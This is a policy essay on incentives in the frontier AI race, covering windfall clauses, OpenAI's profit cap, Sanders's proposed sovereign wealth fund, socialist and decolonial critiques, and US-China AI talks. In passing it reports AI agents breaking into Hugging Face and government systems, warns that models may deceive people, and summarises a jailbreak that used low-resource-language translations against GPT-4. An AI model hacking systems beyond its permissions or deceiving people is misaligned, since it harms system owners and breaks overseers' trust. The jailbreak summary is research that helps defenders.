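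| OpenAI eventually pays out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,500 billion | $1,300 billion |

The charity does better with the stake if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but better with the cap if OpenAI becomes richer than any company in history, which was the case the cap was meant for. The foundation's rights to more shares would narrow the gap in the last row, but would have to be enormous to close it.

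The foundation gives grants to organizations it selects, mainly for health research, communities and AI safety. It pays no dividend to the public, so nobody outside it can claim a share of the $167 billion.

### Levies and caps in the two-lab table

Sharing the profits seems to answer the profit objection directly. The two-lab table shows how far the answer goes. Here is what Lab A keeps under a 50 percent levy and under caps at various levels, if the same rule applies to both labs:

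| | Both slow | A races alone | A slows alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 50% levy | 400 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Cap of 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Cap of 800 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| Cap of 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 400 |

A 50 percent levy halves every payoff, but Lab A still earns more by racing, getting 500 instead of 400 if Lab B slows and 200 instead of 100 if Lab B races. Racing still pays more under any levy below 100 percent, including the rates in the windfall clause. OpenAI's foundation now owns about 26 percent of the company, which works like a levy at that rate. Under it, a lone racer's other shareholders would keep 740, compared with 592 if both labs slowed.

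A cap above 1,000 has no effect, because no lab ever earns enough to reach it. OpenAI's hundredfold cap likewise had no effect for most of the time it was in place.

A cap of 400 does more. If Lab B slows, Lab A keeps 400 whether it races or slows, so it gains nothing by breaking a truce. If Lab B races, Lab A keeps 400 by racing and only 200 by slowing, so it still loses if it slows alone. A cap of 800 has the same effect and is better for the labs, since each then earns 800 in a truce and only 400 in a race.

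With a cap at these levels, the labs' trust in each other affects their incentive to race, which it did not in the original table. With a cap of 800, Lab A's expected gain from racing is 200 times the chance that Lab B races. If Lab A is 99 percent sure that Lab B won't race, that gain is only 2, and a small fine or some concern about the danger would be enough to stop Lab A from racing. A low cap would therefore work well alongside inspectors who can show each lab what the other is doing, but would achieve little without them.

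A levy also lowers the fine needed to enforce a binding limit. A 50 percent levy cuts the advantage of racing from 200 to 100, so a fine of just over 100 is enough to make each lab slow down, as long as the lab pays the fine out of its after-levy profit.

The people who receive the money may also want their lab to race. A charity that gets half of Lab A's profits receives 500 if Lab A races alone and 400 if both labs slow. A common fund that collects from both labs gains most when both slow, receiving 800, compared with 600 if one races and 400 if both do. OpenAI's foundation is in a similar position to the charity, because its assets are almost entirely a stake in one lab. Its legal duty is to the mission, and its safety committee can halt a release, but every halt could reduce the value of what it owns.

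### If the labs care where the money goes

The table assumes that a lab puts no value on money it gives away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) drops that assumption and finds that a windfall clause can make a race much safer.

They start from an earlier model in which firms race to build a very powerful AI. Each firm chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that everyone avoids a disaster. The leader's safety is its lead divided by "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a firm, from 0, where the firm does not mind losing, to 1, where losing is as bad as the disaster.

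Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Now suppose every firm promises to donate half the prize, and that firms consider a donation to good causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing now matters less, since half of the winner's prize goes to causes the loser also values. Enmity falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.28,

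the leader's safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. The leader itself is better off, because a safer win of a smaller prize is worth more to it than a dangerous win of the whole prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms have even more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they seldom want to leave once they know who is ahead. To make sure that nobody signs alone, the clause would take effect only when every competitor had joined.

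The result depends on the 20 percent figure. A firm that cares only about its own profit gains nothing from a donation, so in the model a donation is as bad for it as a disaster. If 0.2 is changed to 1 for such a firm, the fraction above returns to 0.5 and the clause has no effect on safety.

The two-lab table leads to a similar result. Under a 50 percent levy, a lab would choose to slow if it valued a dollar donated by either lab at more than half a dollar of its own. Under a 20 percent levy, it would have to value a donated dollar at more than two of its own, which even a generous company is unlikely to do. To change behavior in the race, a windfall clause has to take a large share of the profits of companies whose owners care about the cause. Investors who buy shares for the return are not such owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both needed a great deal of money from them.

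### Gifts and democratic claims

Better incentives would not satisfy critics who object that the company decides whether to make the promise. Even a binding windfall clause is a gift from the company, whereas a tax is a claim that voters make through their government. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate, and they say that the clause is no substitute for taxation and cannot prevent it. But one reason they give companies to sign is that governments might then tax them less. If the clause has that effect, it weakens political pressure for the tax they say they support.

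One proposed partial solution would let an independent body decide that a suitable government windfall tax replaced the clause, so that the company did not pay twice. Parliaments could still tax, but unelected experts would judge whether a tax was fair enough to end the company's promise.

*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different things people mean by that phrase, gives the public a stronger claim to AI profits. It argues that sharing them would compensate people for the centuries of human work and creativity that went into the training data. On this view the companies owe the money, so sharing it is not philanthropy. The paper still presents the windfall clause as a middle way, partly on the grounds that taxes may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits.

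The deeper objection is that the windfall clause shares out profits but leaves the technology in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the clause, acknowledge this and say they sympathize with people who find it unacceptable. If companies paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes. A public fund with voting stock in the labs, which Sanders has proposed, would give the public more control.

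OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than a windfall distributor would, because it appoints the company's directors. But the people who run it come mostly from the company. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's work on AI resilience, and a former OpenAI vice president leads its work with charities. They may spend the money well, but the unions and charities that campaigned in 2025 still have no vote on how it is spent, and their earlier advice was not binding. Brian Mittendorf, a professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that people focus on whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that whether the product serves humanity matters just as much.

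### Promises that change before they bind

OpenAI's cap also supports the complaint that companies revise their promises before they have to keep them. OpenAI adopted a loose cap, reportedly loosened it further, and removed it before it produced any payment to the charity. Anthropic similarly abandoned its pledge to pause.

Defenders of windfall clauses can argue that a company could not change one alone, because it would be a contract with an outside party, whereas Anthropic changed its own policy and OpenAI had reserved the right to update its structure. This is a good argument for using a contract, but the OpenAI case shows how one could still fail. OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim to everything above the cap, and its board accepted a stake in place of that claim. A company could renegotiate a windfall clause in the same way if the distributor was friendly, short of money or afraid of a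 long lawsuit.

The public's protection would then depend on who else could object. In OpenAI's case, two attorneys general could, and they used their power to preserve the nonprofit's control. O'Keefe and colleagues mention giving some or all members of the public the right to challenge the fund's management in court as a possible safeguard. Extending that right to the contract itself would make a quiet renegotiation much harder, but it would also make companies less willing to sign.

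### The defenders' reply

The windfall clause was meant to help people who lost their jobs to automation, limit extreme inequality and make rapid economic change less violent. The proposal never claimed that the clause would end the race. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a short early version, says it is not a "bullet-proof solution". The full report says its authors are "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause at all, and that it might not be worth pursuing if it gave investors a reason to favor companies that had not signed it.

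A windfall clause can be worth having even if labs go on racing, just as a pension scheme can be worth having even though it does not stop industrial accidents. But a company that the public has asked to slow down does not meet that demand by offering to share its profits, because racing is still its better choice under the levy, whatever its rivals do. Someone who loses a job to AI also gets nothing from the clause unless a single company's profits reach at least 0.1% of world output, and very little until one company's profits reach 1%.

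A government could enact the windfall schedule as a tax, with lower thresholds, and O'Keefe and colleagues say they would welcome taxes that serve the same aims. The tax would not need the companies' consent, and no board could negotiate it away. They still object that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. The leading labs are nearly all in the United States and China, so most of the world would have no claim on the money.

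## Public ownership of half the labs' stock

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and self-described democratic socialist, wants the public to have both a share of the money from AI and a say in what the companies build. A windfall tax would give it only some of the money. In a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that the wealth should benefit everyone because AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He proposed to collect the public's share in stock and hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the ones Norway and Alaska built from oil.

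### What the bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares, enough to leave a sovereign wealth fund holding 50 percent of their stock. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, because 50 would give the fund only a third. This would halve every existing owner's percentage, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26 percent would fall to about 13. If a company later gave 10 new shares to its staff, it would owe the fund 10 more.

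The fund would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, which matters in companies whose founders hold extra votes. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds another 20 shares with ten votes each. The founder controls 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 percent. After the tax, the fund also has 280 votes, and the founder's portion drops to 36 percent. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it.

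A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors on each company's board. The president would nominate the members from lists that congressional leaders supply. One seat would go to a labor representative, and no more than four members could belong to the same party. The fund's directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

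Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Taken literally, this rule would stop Microsoft from owning part of OpenAI and Amazon from owning part of Anthropic, the kind of cross-holding that worries the antimonopoly left. But the fund would then own a large stake in every major American lab.

The fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill provides for a yearly payout of 5 percent, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. For half their stock to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would need a combined value of $14 trillion. Anthropic, at the value expected for its share sale, would make up only about a tenth of that, so most of the fund would have to be stock in other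 businesses, such as chipmakers and cloud companies.

The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, which a lab that loses money is unlikely to pay. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", though it conceded that Sanders would collect the stock before they burned more. Payments could also vary a lot. Alaska's fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

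Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's page on the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), listed no further action by August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders could introduce it again, but Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, presumably by arguing that it seizes property without compensation.

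Public stakes in AI companies have support beyond Sanders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds with a share in AI, and Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry. The American Prospect (2026), a left-liberal magazine, argues that any industry that is essential to public life and has huge revenues should be open to public co-ownership. In contrast, it compares Trump's approach to that of Louis XIV. Altman rejected Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake but remained open to more talks, according to the socialist group Workers' Voice (2026).

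### The argument among socialists

Workers' Voice asked why Sanders would let billionaires keep half of an industry that workers created. The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site (2026) predicted that the same executives would go on running the companies for profit, with the state as "a junior partner". Both wrote before Sanders published the bill. Half the votes and a legal duty to put public safety above profit would make the state more than a junior partner, but private shareholders would still own half the stock, and the bill doesn't replace any executives.

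Dustin Guastella defends the proposal in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the public built AI and should own it. He also argues that the government will eventually have to deal with the dangers of mass layoffs, which tech leaders predict, and a financial crash. AI companies make up roughly a third of the American stock market. If the boom ends in a taxpayer rescue, Guastella wants the public to take ownership, which it largely failed to do after the 2008 crash.

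The rescue argument is strong, because a government can demand a great deal from a company that will otherwise fail. But Sanders's bill would take the stock without paying for it and forbid the fund to rescue insolvent companies. If the bubble burst after the bill became law, the public would lose no invested money but would own half of companies worth much less.

Later in July, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* replied that the technology itself is the problem. It argues that workers can bargain for better pay when employers can't get their knowledge more cheaply elsewhere. Investors spend billions on machines that "know things" to create a cheaper source, so employers save on wages. On this view, AI transfers income and power from workers to owners no matter who holds the stock. The article calls for a socialist movement against AI.

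The fund's finances partly support this argument. Investors value AI companies at trillions of dollars partly because they expect them to replace workers. If the commission used its votes to protect jobs, the companies would probably be worth less and the payouts would shrink. If it let the companies replace workers, someone who lost a $60,000 job would get about $1,000 a year from the fund. So the commission would face much of the same pressure as a private owner. But the claim that nationalizing AI would change nothing is exaggerated, because a commission with half the votes and a duty to workers could refuse to sell an employer a product that a private board would sell.

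A third article, Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), accepts public ownership but argues that the left has confused it with democratic control. Workers whose jobs are at risk may be the largest stakeholders in AI, and the article argues that they should help decide how companies develop and use it. It says elected officials can't be trusted to decide for them, and points out that Trump also favors government stakes. This is a fair criticism of the bill, under which unions could not choose their own representative on the commission. The labor member would come from a list that the Senate majority leader submits.

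### Whether technology is neutral

The argument in Jacobin depends on whether a machine built to save wages can serve other purposes. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies and writes from outside the socialist tradition, doubts that it can. His *Extinction-level capitalism* applies the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies are political by nature. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The harvester favored the largest growers even though a public institution, the University of California, developed it.

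*Socialism After AI*, the essay in The Ideas Letter, also rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool socialists can simply take over. It cites the historian David Noble, who found that when industry could automate in several ways, companies chose the ones that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when these were less efficient. The chatbot also resulted from companies' choices to gather text cheaply, charge for access and design a conversational interface that encourages attachment.

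But if companies chose this form of AI, other people could choose a different one. The essay describes a future in which cities run open models on local documents for schools and clinics, and artists and archivists build models for endangered languages. This is much more hopeful than the call in Jacobin for a movement against AI. It also suggests that votes at annual meetings come too late, after engineers have made most of the choices that matter.

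### Schneier's case against pausing

In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that pauses in research, moratoria on data centers and government screening of frontier models treat social problems as technical ones. They write that companies constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. They would make companies pay for their energy use and environmental damage, tax and redistribute their profits, and strongly enforce antitrust law. They want to steer AI toward public benefit without slowing it down.

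If the market pushes companies to train at a reckless scale, though, a legal limit on training directly addresses a social problem. Schneier and Nathan Sanders add that China's success with openly released models shows that any pledge to scale back is futile. This is a good objection to a pledge by American companies alone, but a weak one to a treaty that includes China.

Their division also leaves out the danger that worries safety advocates most. They list keeping models within their guardrails as a technical problem on which developers have made progress. But higher taxes or stronger antitrust enforcement would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face or made GPT-6.1 Astra safe to release. A pause gives researchers time to work on the problem, regardless of who profits from the result.

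Schneier and Nathan Sanders point to Apertus, a language model built jointly by Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centers, as an alternative to both corporate and authoritarian AI. Its developers, who had no investors to repay, used only data licensed for AI training and existing public computers powered by hydroelectricity.

A public model like this could give schools and hospitals an option that no company controls. But Apertus avoids the race by not trying to match the most capable models, so it does little to slow the labs that do. A public lab that wanted to catch up would have to compete with those labs for staff. A paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, argues that government could build a cheaper workforce of people who believe in the mission. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a commentary on that paper,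 calls the claim "nonsensical", because building leading AI takes far more specialized knowledge than running an ordinary government website. This is one opinion, but the cost of talent is a serious obstacle for any public lab at the frontier.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders also doubt Bernie Sanders's proposed fund. Their June essay on Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argues that Norway's oil holdings have not pushed companies toward greener policies, and that Norway's dependence on the companies has discouraged its government from acting on climate. American public pension funds have a similar problem, because their duty to earn money outweighs any plan to use their shares for the public good. The two writers would share the wealth through taxes and treat control of the companies as a separate aim.

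The bill deals with the pension fund problem by allowing the fund's directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't deal with the government's dependence. A safety law that halved the companies' value would cut everyone's yearly payment from about $1,000 to $500, and voters would notice. In Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government, which already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them, can't do so neutrally if it also owns them.

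### A public lab still has rivals

Safety advocates also reply to the socialist left that labs need binding limits under any ownership model, including the fund and full nationalization, because a public lab still faces rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in state programs without shareholders, and they limited their arsenals through treaties.

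An essay on ZNetwork, a left-wing site, takes a similar view. It asks readers to imagine a switch that could leave AI alone, pause it until an independent agency approved a plan, or shut it down permanently. It reports the fear that AI could harm or even eradicate humanity "no matter who owns it". The writer also believes the leading executives now want power more than profit, because each thinks whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. The only evidence for these motives is interviews and the writer's inference. But if the writer is right, removing the profit would leave much of the race in place, since governments want power too.

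Public ownership could still help if it made a lab count the harm its racing does to the public. Suppose racing adds 300 in expected harm. In the two-lab table, a private lab gains 200 more by racing than by slowing, so it ignores the harm and races. A public lab that counted the harm as its own loss would be 100 worse off by racing, so it would slow down regardless of what its rival did. However, the rival would still race, and in Gan's model restraint by one lab achieves less than a third of what a common rule does. And the public lab would itself race if the government valued beating a foreign rival at more than 100.

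### One owner for every lab

Ownership changes the race more when the same owner holds stakes in several labs. Let *w* be how much Lab A values a dollar earned by Lab B, relative to a dollar of its own. If Lab B slows, slowing is worth 800 + 800*w* to Lab A and racing is worth 1,000 + 200*w*. If Lab B races, slowing is worth 200 + 1,000*w* and racing is worth 400 + 400*w*. In both cases, slowing is better for Lab A when *w* is above one third.

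A fund that owns half of each lab could reach that level. The fund cares equally about both labs' profits, while Lab A's private shareholders care only about Lab A. If the board weighs its owners by their votes, it counts each dollar of Lab B's profit as half a dollar. Each cell below shows Lab A's own profit plus half of Lab B's:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 800 + 400 = 1,200 | 200 + 500 = 700 |
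| **Lab A races** | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 400 + 200 = 600 |

Lab A now does better by 100 if it slows, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Each lab therefore has a reason to slow without a fine, a treaty or trust in the other. Under the same weighting, a 25 percent stake in each lab would not be enough.

The fund's other holdings would weaken this effect. When both labs slow, they spend 800 less in total, and much of that money would have gone to chipmakers and cloud companies that the fund also half owns. If all of it would have gone to them and half would have been profit, the fund gains 400 from the labs and loses 200 from their suppliers, so it still prefers a slowdown, but by half as much.

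The fund would coordinate the labs through shared ownership, so it is open to the cartel charge. It would raise the same worry as Microsoft's and Amazon's stakes in the labs, and it would gain from weaker competition on prices and wages as well as on research. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns that a government shareholder could also "protect incumbents". Unlike a private cartel, Sanders's commission would have to consider public safety, publish its votes every quarter and pass the fund's earnings on to the public. But the slowdown would still harm customers by delaying progress, and a commission that wanted larger payouts would have a reason to overlook that harm.

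The bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing AI companies in any way that coordinates, or "has the effect of coordinating", how they compete. Voting for a joint slowdown would almost certainly break this rule. The fund's directors would have to treat each lab as if it were the only one the fund owned, which returns *w* to zero and makes racing more profitable. Sanders said in June that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Under his bill, the commission could use that ability without legal risk on only one lab at a time, leaving that lab with 200 while its rival earned 1,000. Courts would have to decide whether voting for the same safety rule at every lab counted as coordination.

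Congress could let the commission coordinate safety measures but forbid it to coordinate prices or wages, which would be an antitrust exemption with a public body in charge. A statute that limited every lab directly would achieve the same slowdown and also cover labs the fund didn't own, such as one that trains powerful models but has less than $200 million in sales.

Like a national law, the fund could not reach a lab in China. The American labs would give no weight to a Chinese lab's profit, so the original two-lab table would still describe their race with it. John Case of the Communist Party USA rejects nationalization on related grounds in the party's *Nationalization*, arguing that it is the wrong answer to a technology that crosses borders and that a Marxist should not start from the nation.

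## International coordination seen from the Global South

Most governments have no frontier lab to buy into, fine or slow down. The most capable models come almost entirely from the United States and China, so those two countries would decide on a pause or a treaty and about 190 others would have to accept the result. Decolonial critics object to this arrangement even when they like the rules. They are concerned with the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of them former colonies.

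### Who was in the room

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Signatories included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. On the second day a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies to work together on testing new models. That group did not include China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America.

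The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a separate ministers' statement. China attended but did not sign it.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later India became the first Global South country to host a summit in the series. Common Dreams (2026) reported that India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the final declaration. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

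The agenda widened as attendance grew. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. Safety advocates saw the Paris summit as a retreat, and Amodei called it a missed opportunity. A decolonial critic could see progress, because more governments took part and discussed more kinds of harm. But the United States withdrew as other countries joined, so the larger meetings had less influence over the companies that train frontier models. The change of government in Washington probably explains the withdrawal better than the wider agenda does.

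The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted the missing countries in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It took seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, among them the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), a G7 statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Then it checked which of the UN's 193 members belonged to each. The seven countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, and 118 countries belonged to none:

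| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others, including the US | 29 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **118** |

The count measures membership, not influence. Rwanda signed at Bletchley, so it is not among the 118, but it had no part in the testing group. The advisory body also wanted a larger role for the UN, and the figures helped its case.

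It recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that no country alone can understand the effects of AI, and that the panel would give every country facts it could trust. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, which was not true of any of the summits, but neither body can make a lab slow down.

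### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that could slow frontier AI development, have also held their own talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

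Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. He and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The channel addresses a real danger. If AI agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could currently convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack. The channel's value depends on details that neither side has published, such as what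 counts as an incident and who answers. It also connects only the US and China, so it would not have alerted Australia when OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal.

Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

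Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. During the same trip, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. As of 4 December, there seem to be no public reports that the round took place or that either side cancelled it.

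The chip dispute had worsened in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Many of those companies had been renting computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia because they could not buy the chips themselves, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On 4 December China's foreign ministry accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

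So far the talks have produced no limits that could bind poorer countries or anyone else. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told journalists before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The decolonial objection is therefore mainly that the talks could lead to two governments writing the first rules for frontier AI in private, leaving everyone else to join later on terms they did not choose.

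### The decolonial argument

Mohamed, Png and Isaac gave the argument its best-known form in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's frontier AI lab. They start from coloniality, the patterns of power between former colonizers and the colonized that outlast formal empire and still shape who owns things, who works for whom and whose knowledge counts. They use this history to anticipate where a new technology is likely to do harm.

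Mohamed and colleagues sort the harms of AI into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Exploitation includes the hidden, badly paid work of labeling the data from which models learn, and the testing of risky systems on people with little legal protection. For example, they write that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election before using them in richer countries. They include AI rules under dispossession, asking whom the standards protect and who has the power to spread them.

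They want AI researchers to examine the assumptions in their own work, learn from the people they usually set out to teach, and build political communities with them. Their remedies do not include limits on training. This approach would change who makes the technology and for whom, but it would not help a government decide whether to sign a particular treaty.

The labor complaint is the best documented, and it extends beyond OpenAI's low-paid Kenyan contractors. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data workers and content moderators wrote to President Biden that their conditions amounted to modern-day slavery. They wanted fair pay, safe work and the right to organize. A pause would give them none of this, and some of them might lose their jobs, because a lab that stops training new models needs fewer people to label data. This is a reason to write labor standards into any agreement, for instance by making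 a lab's right to operate depend on how its contractors treat their staff.

The complaint about minerals holds better for some materials than others. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more tantalum than any other country, but its miners see little of the value. Manufacturers use the metal in capacitors for servers and other electronic equipment. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in chips, and has restricted exports to put pressure on the United States. The difference seems to depend on whether a strong state controls the supply. Congo could in principle use its mines to bargain in treaty talks, but this would be hard because its government does not fully control its mining regions.

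Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI made in the West suits African problems poorly, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. If she is right, offering poorer countries access to American or Chinese models could deepen the dependence that the critics want to end.

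#### Whose risks count

At Bletchley, governments focused on what the newest models might do, such as help someone build a weapon or escape human control. In New Delhi, Guterres spoke of inequality, biased systems, exploitation, and the energy and water that data centers use. Decolonial critics think the Bletchley concerns reflect the worries of people who are safe from the harms Guterres named.

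Safety advocates reply that a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would harm every country, including those that have never trained a model. Those countries would also get none of the 800 that each lab gets from a slowdown in the two-lab table. On this view, the Global South has more reason than anyone to want the labs to slow, because it faces part of the danger and gets the smallest share of the profits.

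Some people outside rich countries also fear extinction from AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. Andrew Yao, one of China's most honored computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. MIRI also wrote the 2025 treaty draft, so it had an interest in finding such quotations. They come from scientists in a country with its own frontier labs, so they are weaker evidence of what people in Ghana or Bolivia think.

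The two lists also overlap more than either side usually admits. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to GPT-4. They report in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that the model gave harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with about 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is an old model now, and developers have had time to fix this weakness. But it shows how neglect of African languages can endanger people everywhere, since anyone with a translation program could have used the same method. A testing regime that included African researchers would probably have caught the weakness sooner.

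### The nuclear comparison

The closest precedent for a treaty led by a few powers is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for it.

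India refused to sign, and in 1998 its government's envoy Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Critics of AI treaties fear the same bargain, in which most countries give something up at once and the leaders promise to do so later. The draft by Scher and colleagues resembles the nuclear treaty in some respects and differs in others:

| | Nuclear treaty | 2025 AI draft |
|---|---|---|
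| Who stops | Countries without the weapon | Every member, including the US and China |
| What the leaders keep | Their weapons, while they negotiate | Models already trained above the limit |
| Peaceful uses | A right to nuclear energy, under inspection | Continued use of existing AI, and possibly access to computing |
| Who can block a change | The five nuclear powers, among others | The US and China, and any later council members |
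| Notice to leave | Three months | Twelve months |

The AI draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one important respect. The leaders would have to stop first, because they are the ones training models above the limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks.

The second row supports the critics, because the treaty would entrench the leading countries as well as the leading companies. A latecomer could train a model with at most 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the total for a model trained with 10²⁶ before the treaty. Openly released models narrow the gap, since anyone can download them, but the draft also limits further training of existing models.

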